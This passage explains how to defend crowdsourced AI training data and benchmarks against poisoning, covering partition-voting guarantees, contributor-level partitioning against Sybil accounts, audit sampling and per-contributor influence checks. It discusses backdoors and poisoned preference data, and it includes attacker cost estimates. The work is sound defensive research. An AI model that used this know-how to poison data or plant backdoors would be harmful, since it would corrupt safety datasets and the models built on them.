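The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than it seems. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comparisons have $s_i = 1$ and the rest have $s_i = 0.2$. With no defence, 100 reversals can shift the average pull by at most $100/10{,}000 = 0.01$. After the top 100 are removed, 100 reversals can shift it by at most $100 \times 0.2/9{,}900 \approx 0.002$. But discarding honest comparisons also shifts the average, by up to 0.012 according to the simplest of the paper's bounds. The total of 0.014 is worse than the undefended 0.01, and the same is true for any set of scores. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments, in which the defence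 could do more harm than it prevented when the attacker reversed only a small share of labels.

Organisers must also choose $K$ without knowing how many labels are false. If $K$ is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, they throw away good data. The comparisons with the largest $s_i$ are those whose answers differ most, such as a refusal and detailed instructions, so a safety project would discard some of its most informative votes.

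### A guarantee from many separate models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, offer a guarantee that holds however cleverly an attacker designs the poisoned items. It applies to models that sort inputs into categories:

1. Assign each training item to one of several partitions by a fixed calculation on the item's own content.
2. Train a separate model on each partition.
3. For each new input, let all the models vote, and use the most common answer.

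Adding or removing an item changes only one partition, and so at most one vote. An item's partition must depend only on the item itself, because otherwise an attacker could add one item and shift many others into different partitions.

Suppose there are 50 models, of which 35 choose "unsafe" and 10 choose "safe", with the other five split among other labels. In the worst case, each poisoned partition moves a vote from "unsafe" to "safe", which narrows the gap by two. Twelve poisoned partitions leave "unsafe" ahead by 23 to 22, and it takes a thirteenth to reverse the result. In general, the answer is safe from

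$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

poisoned partitions, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the top two answers and the brackets mean rounding down. (A tie can cost one more vote, depending on the tie-breaking rule.) The guarantee is that the answer won't change, not that it was right in the first place.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this protection also covers backdoors if the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison. This holds even if no one can recognise the trigger.

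The price is that each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten categories, on which an ordinary model usually gets above 90%. "Tolerance" is the number of changes that at least half of the test images could withstand while keeping the correct answer:

| Partitions | Accuracy, nothing trusted | Tolerance (items added or removed) | Accuracy, only labels untrusted | Tolerance (labels changed) |
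|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 9 | 91% | 25 |
| 250 | 56% | 5 | 90% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 45% | – | 89% | 392 |

More partitions should give more protection, but when neither the images nor the labels are trusted, the models become so weak that their predictions stop agreeing. With 1,000 partitions, they misclassify most images even without an attack. The results are far better when the images are trustworthy, because every model can first learn from all of them without their labels. Projects have this advantage if the organisers supply the items and volunteers only label them.

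Later researchers have improved the method. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), for example, uses each item to train several models. A much better guarantee of this kind may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoning any defence can tolerate. If the conjecture is right, partitioning comes within a constant factor of that limit when the separate models learn as efficiently as possible.

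### Partitioning for language models

Voting is harder when the output is text, because changing one word affects every word after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on each token before any of them continues. They also calculate how much poisoned data it would take to produce one specific harmful output, which is usually more than it takes to change the wording at all.

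In their largest test, the researchers split 50,000 examples of an agent choosing software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate 1-billion-parameter model on each. The combined system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. For the typical request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system issue a different valid tool call. But on one graphics processor, each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 because the 500 models ran one after another. Running them at the same time would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

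The guarantees were weaker for preference data, which was split into 20 partitions. With basic voting, only 10–46% of prompts, depending on the model, were guaranteed to keep even the first token of the reply unchanged if nine comparisons were changed. A more elaborate voting procedure raised this to 42–62%.

Partitioning also worked in practice against an attack far larger than its guarantee covers. Ghitu and Wicker altered 10% of the preference data so that models would bring up a chosen company, person or subject. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.73% of the time against 20 models voting together. This may be because each of the 20 models trained on only about a twentieth of the poisoned comparisons. In other poisoning experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. A majority of clean models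 can't explain the result, because every partition must have contained poison.

### Counting people instead of items

Levine and Feizi's original method protects against a limited number of bad items, so it gives little protection against a contributor who submits many. With 50 partitions, someone who submits 100 items will reach about 43 of them by chance. About 15 items will reach, on average, the 13 partitions needed to reverse a 35–10 vote.

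Organisers can fix this by putting everything from one account into the same partition. Each account can then change at most one of the 50 votes, whether it submits one item or 1,000. Twelve dishonest contributors therefore can't reverse the 35–10 result, even if they coordinate. The proof is the same, with "contributor" in place of "item".

However, the guarantee is still based on the number of accounts, and a Sybil attacker can open several. About 15 accounts would usually cover 13 partitions, which would cost $45 at $3 per phone number. An attacker who can predict which account names go to which partition may need one or two fewer, so organisers should keep the assignment rule secret, but checking identities would help much more. Organisers can also put accounts they suspect are linked, perhaps because they all joined through the same link, into one partition.

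Assigning data by contributor makes the partitions less alike. A volunteer who writes a fifth of the dataset fills one partition with their own work, and each model learns the habits of fewer people. The models will probably disagree more, which narrows the gap between the top answers and weakens the guarantee. Limiting the number of items per person would reduce how much of a partition one volunteer can fill.

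### How many items an audit must include

A project that can't afford 50 models can still have people read a random sample. Suppose $b$ of $N$ items are bad and reviewers draw $m$ items at random. Each bad item escapes the draw with probability $1 - m/N$, so the chance of drawing none of them is approximately

$$\left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^b$$

For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, this must equal 0.05, which gives

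$$m \approx N\left(1 - 0.05^{1/b}\right)$$

| Dataset | Bad items | Sample needed | Share of dataset | Reading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | About 1,390 | 14% | 116 hours |
| 10 million | 250 | About 119,000 | 1.2% | 9,900 hours |

A volunteer project could carry out the first audit, but the second, with the 250 poisoned documents from the gibberish experiments, would take one person more than five years.

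Reviewers may draw a bad item without recognising it. If they recognise a bad item with probability $r$, the chance of finding at least one becomes $1-(1-rm/N)^b$. In the smaller dataset, reviewers who recognise half of the bad items they read have a 76% chance of finding one instead of 95%, and need to read about 2,780 items to reach 95%. If they recognise only 6%, roughly the best rate of the informed judge in *Phantom Transfer*, their chance falls to 15%, and would reach only 71% even if they read all 10,000 items. *Phantom Transfer* didn't formally test human reviewers, but the poisoned items looked harmless to its researchers.

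For the same amount of reading, organisers can often improve their chance of finding bad items by sampling from every contributor instead of randomly from all items. Suppose 500 people wrote 20 items each, and all of one person's items are bad. A sample of one item from each person takes 500 readings and is certain to include a bad one, whereas a simple random sample needs about 1,390 readings for a 95% chance. If only half of that person's items are bad, sampling three items from each contributor gives an 89% chance of including a bad one, against 80% for a random sample of the same size. Once reviewers find a bad item, they should read everything else from that account. Organisers should choose the sample after submissions close, so that nobody can plan around it.

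### Limits on what one contributor can do to a test

If nobody trains on a test set, limiting the number of items each person can contribute caps how far they can move its scores, with almost no downside. If a test averages the scores on 500 items and each person may supply at most five, one dishonest contributor can move a model's score by at most 1 percentage point, and ten who collude can move it by at most 10. Organisers should apply the limit before selecting items and again to the final test, because selection may favour one person's submissions.

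Training data needs a limit on the number of items accepted from each contributor, since even a small percentage of poisoned data can be enough for a backdoor. With a limit of ten items, somebody who needs 50 poisoned examples must use at least five accounts. This is easy without identity checks, but it gives organisers more accounts to notice. Limiting each contributor's percentage of the data does help against attacks like *Phantom Transfer*, where 2,000 poisoned items among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Either kind of limit also excludes good work from the most active volunteers.

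Organisers can check whether any one person has too much influence by recalculating the results without each contributor in turn. If a model averages $S$ on $n$ items, and $\bar s_j$ on the $n_j$ items from contributor $j$, removing that contributor changes its score by

$$\frac{n_j}{n-n_j}\left(S-\bar s_j\right)$$

For example, suppose one contributor wrote 25 items in a test of 500:

| | Score on all 500 items | Score on that contributor's 25 | Score without them |
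|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80.0% | 20% | 83.2% |
| Model B | 82.0% | 100% | 81.1% |

Model B's lead depends entirely on one person's items. The calculation needs only a stored score for each item and a record of who wrote it, so neither model has to be run again. The result gives the organisers 25 items to examine first, but it doesn't prove manipulation, since the contributor may be the only Hausa speaker in the project and have found a real weakness in model A.

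Removing one account at a time won't expose somebody who spread those 25 items over 25 accounts, so organisers can also remove groups, such as everyone who joined on the same day or from the same institution. They can also calculate the smallest number of contributors whose removal would change the ranking. If everyone supplied the same number of items, this is easy to do by removing contributors one by one, starting with those whose items most favour the leading model. A lead that disappears when two of 200 contributors are removed deserves less trust than one that remains after 40 are removed.

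Some items should stay unpublished, so that developers can't train on them. If the organisers divide the items at random, a model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it. With 250 items in each half and a true score of 80%, however, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 7 points. It is safer to divide by contributor, keeping each person's items in the same half. Otherwise, an attacker's false answers could appear in both halves, and a model that had learned them from the public half would score well on the hidden half too. Dividing by contributor makes the halves less similar, so organisers should compare the gap with the gap for models that predate the test. Hidden items also need careful checking before use, as the errors in FrontierMath showed.

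Finally, anyone who publishes a score should state the exact version of the test, with items and answer keys pinned in the same way as code in the Inspect Evals register. Organisers also need a way to replace a version found to contain bad items. If they keep a private record of who supplied each item, they can remove every item from a dishonest account, release a new version and recalculate the old scores without running the models again.
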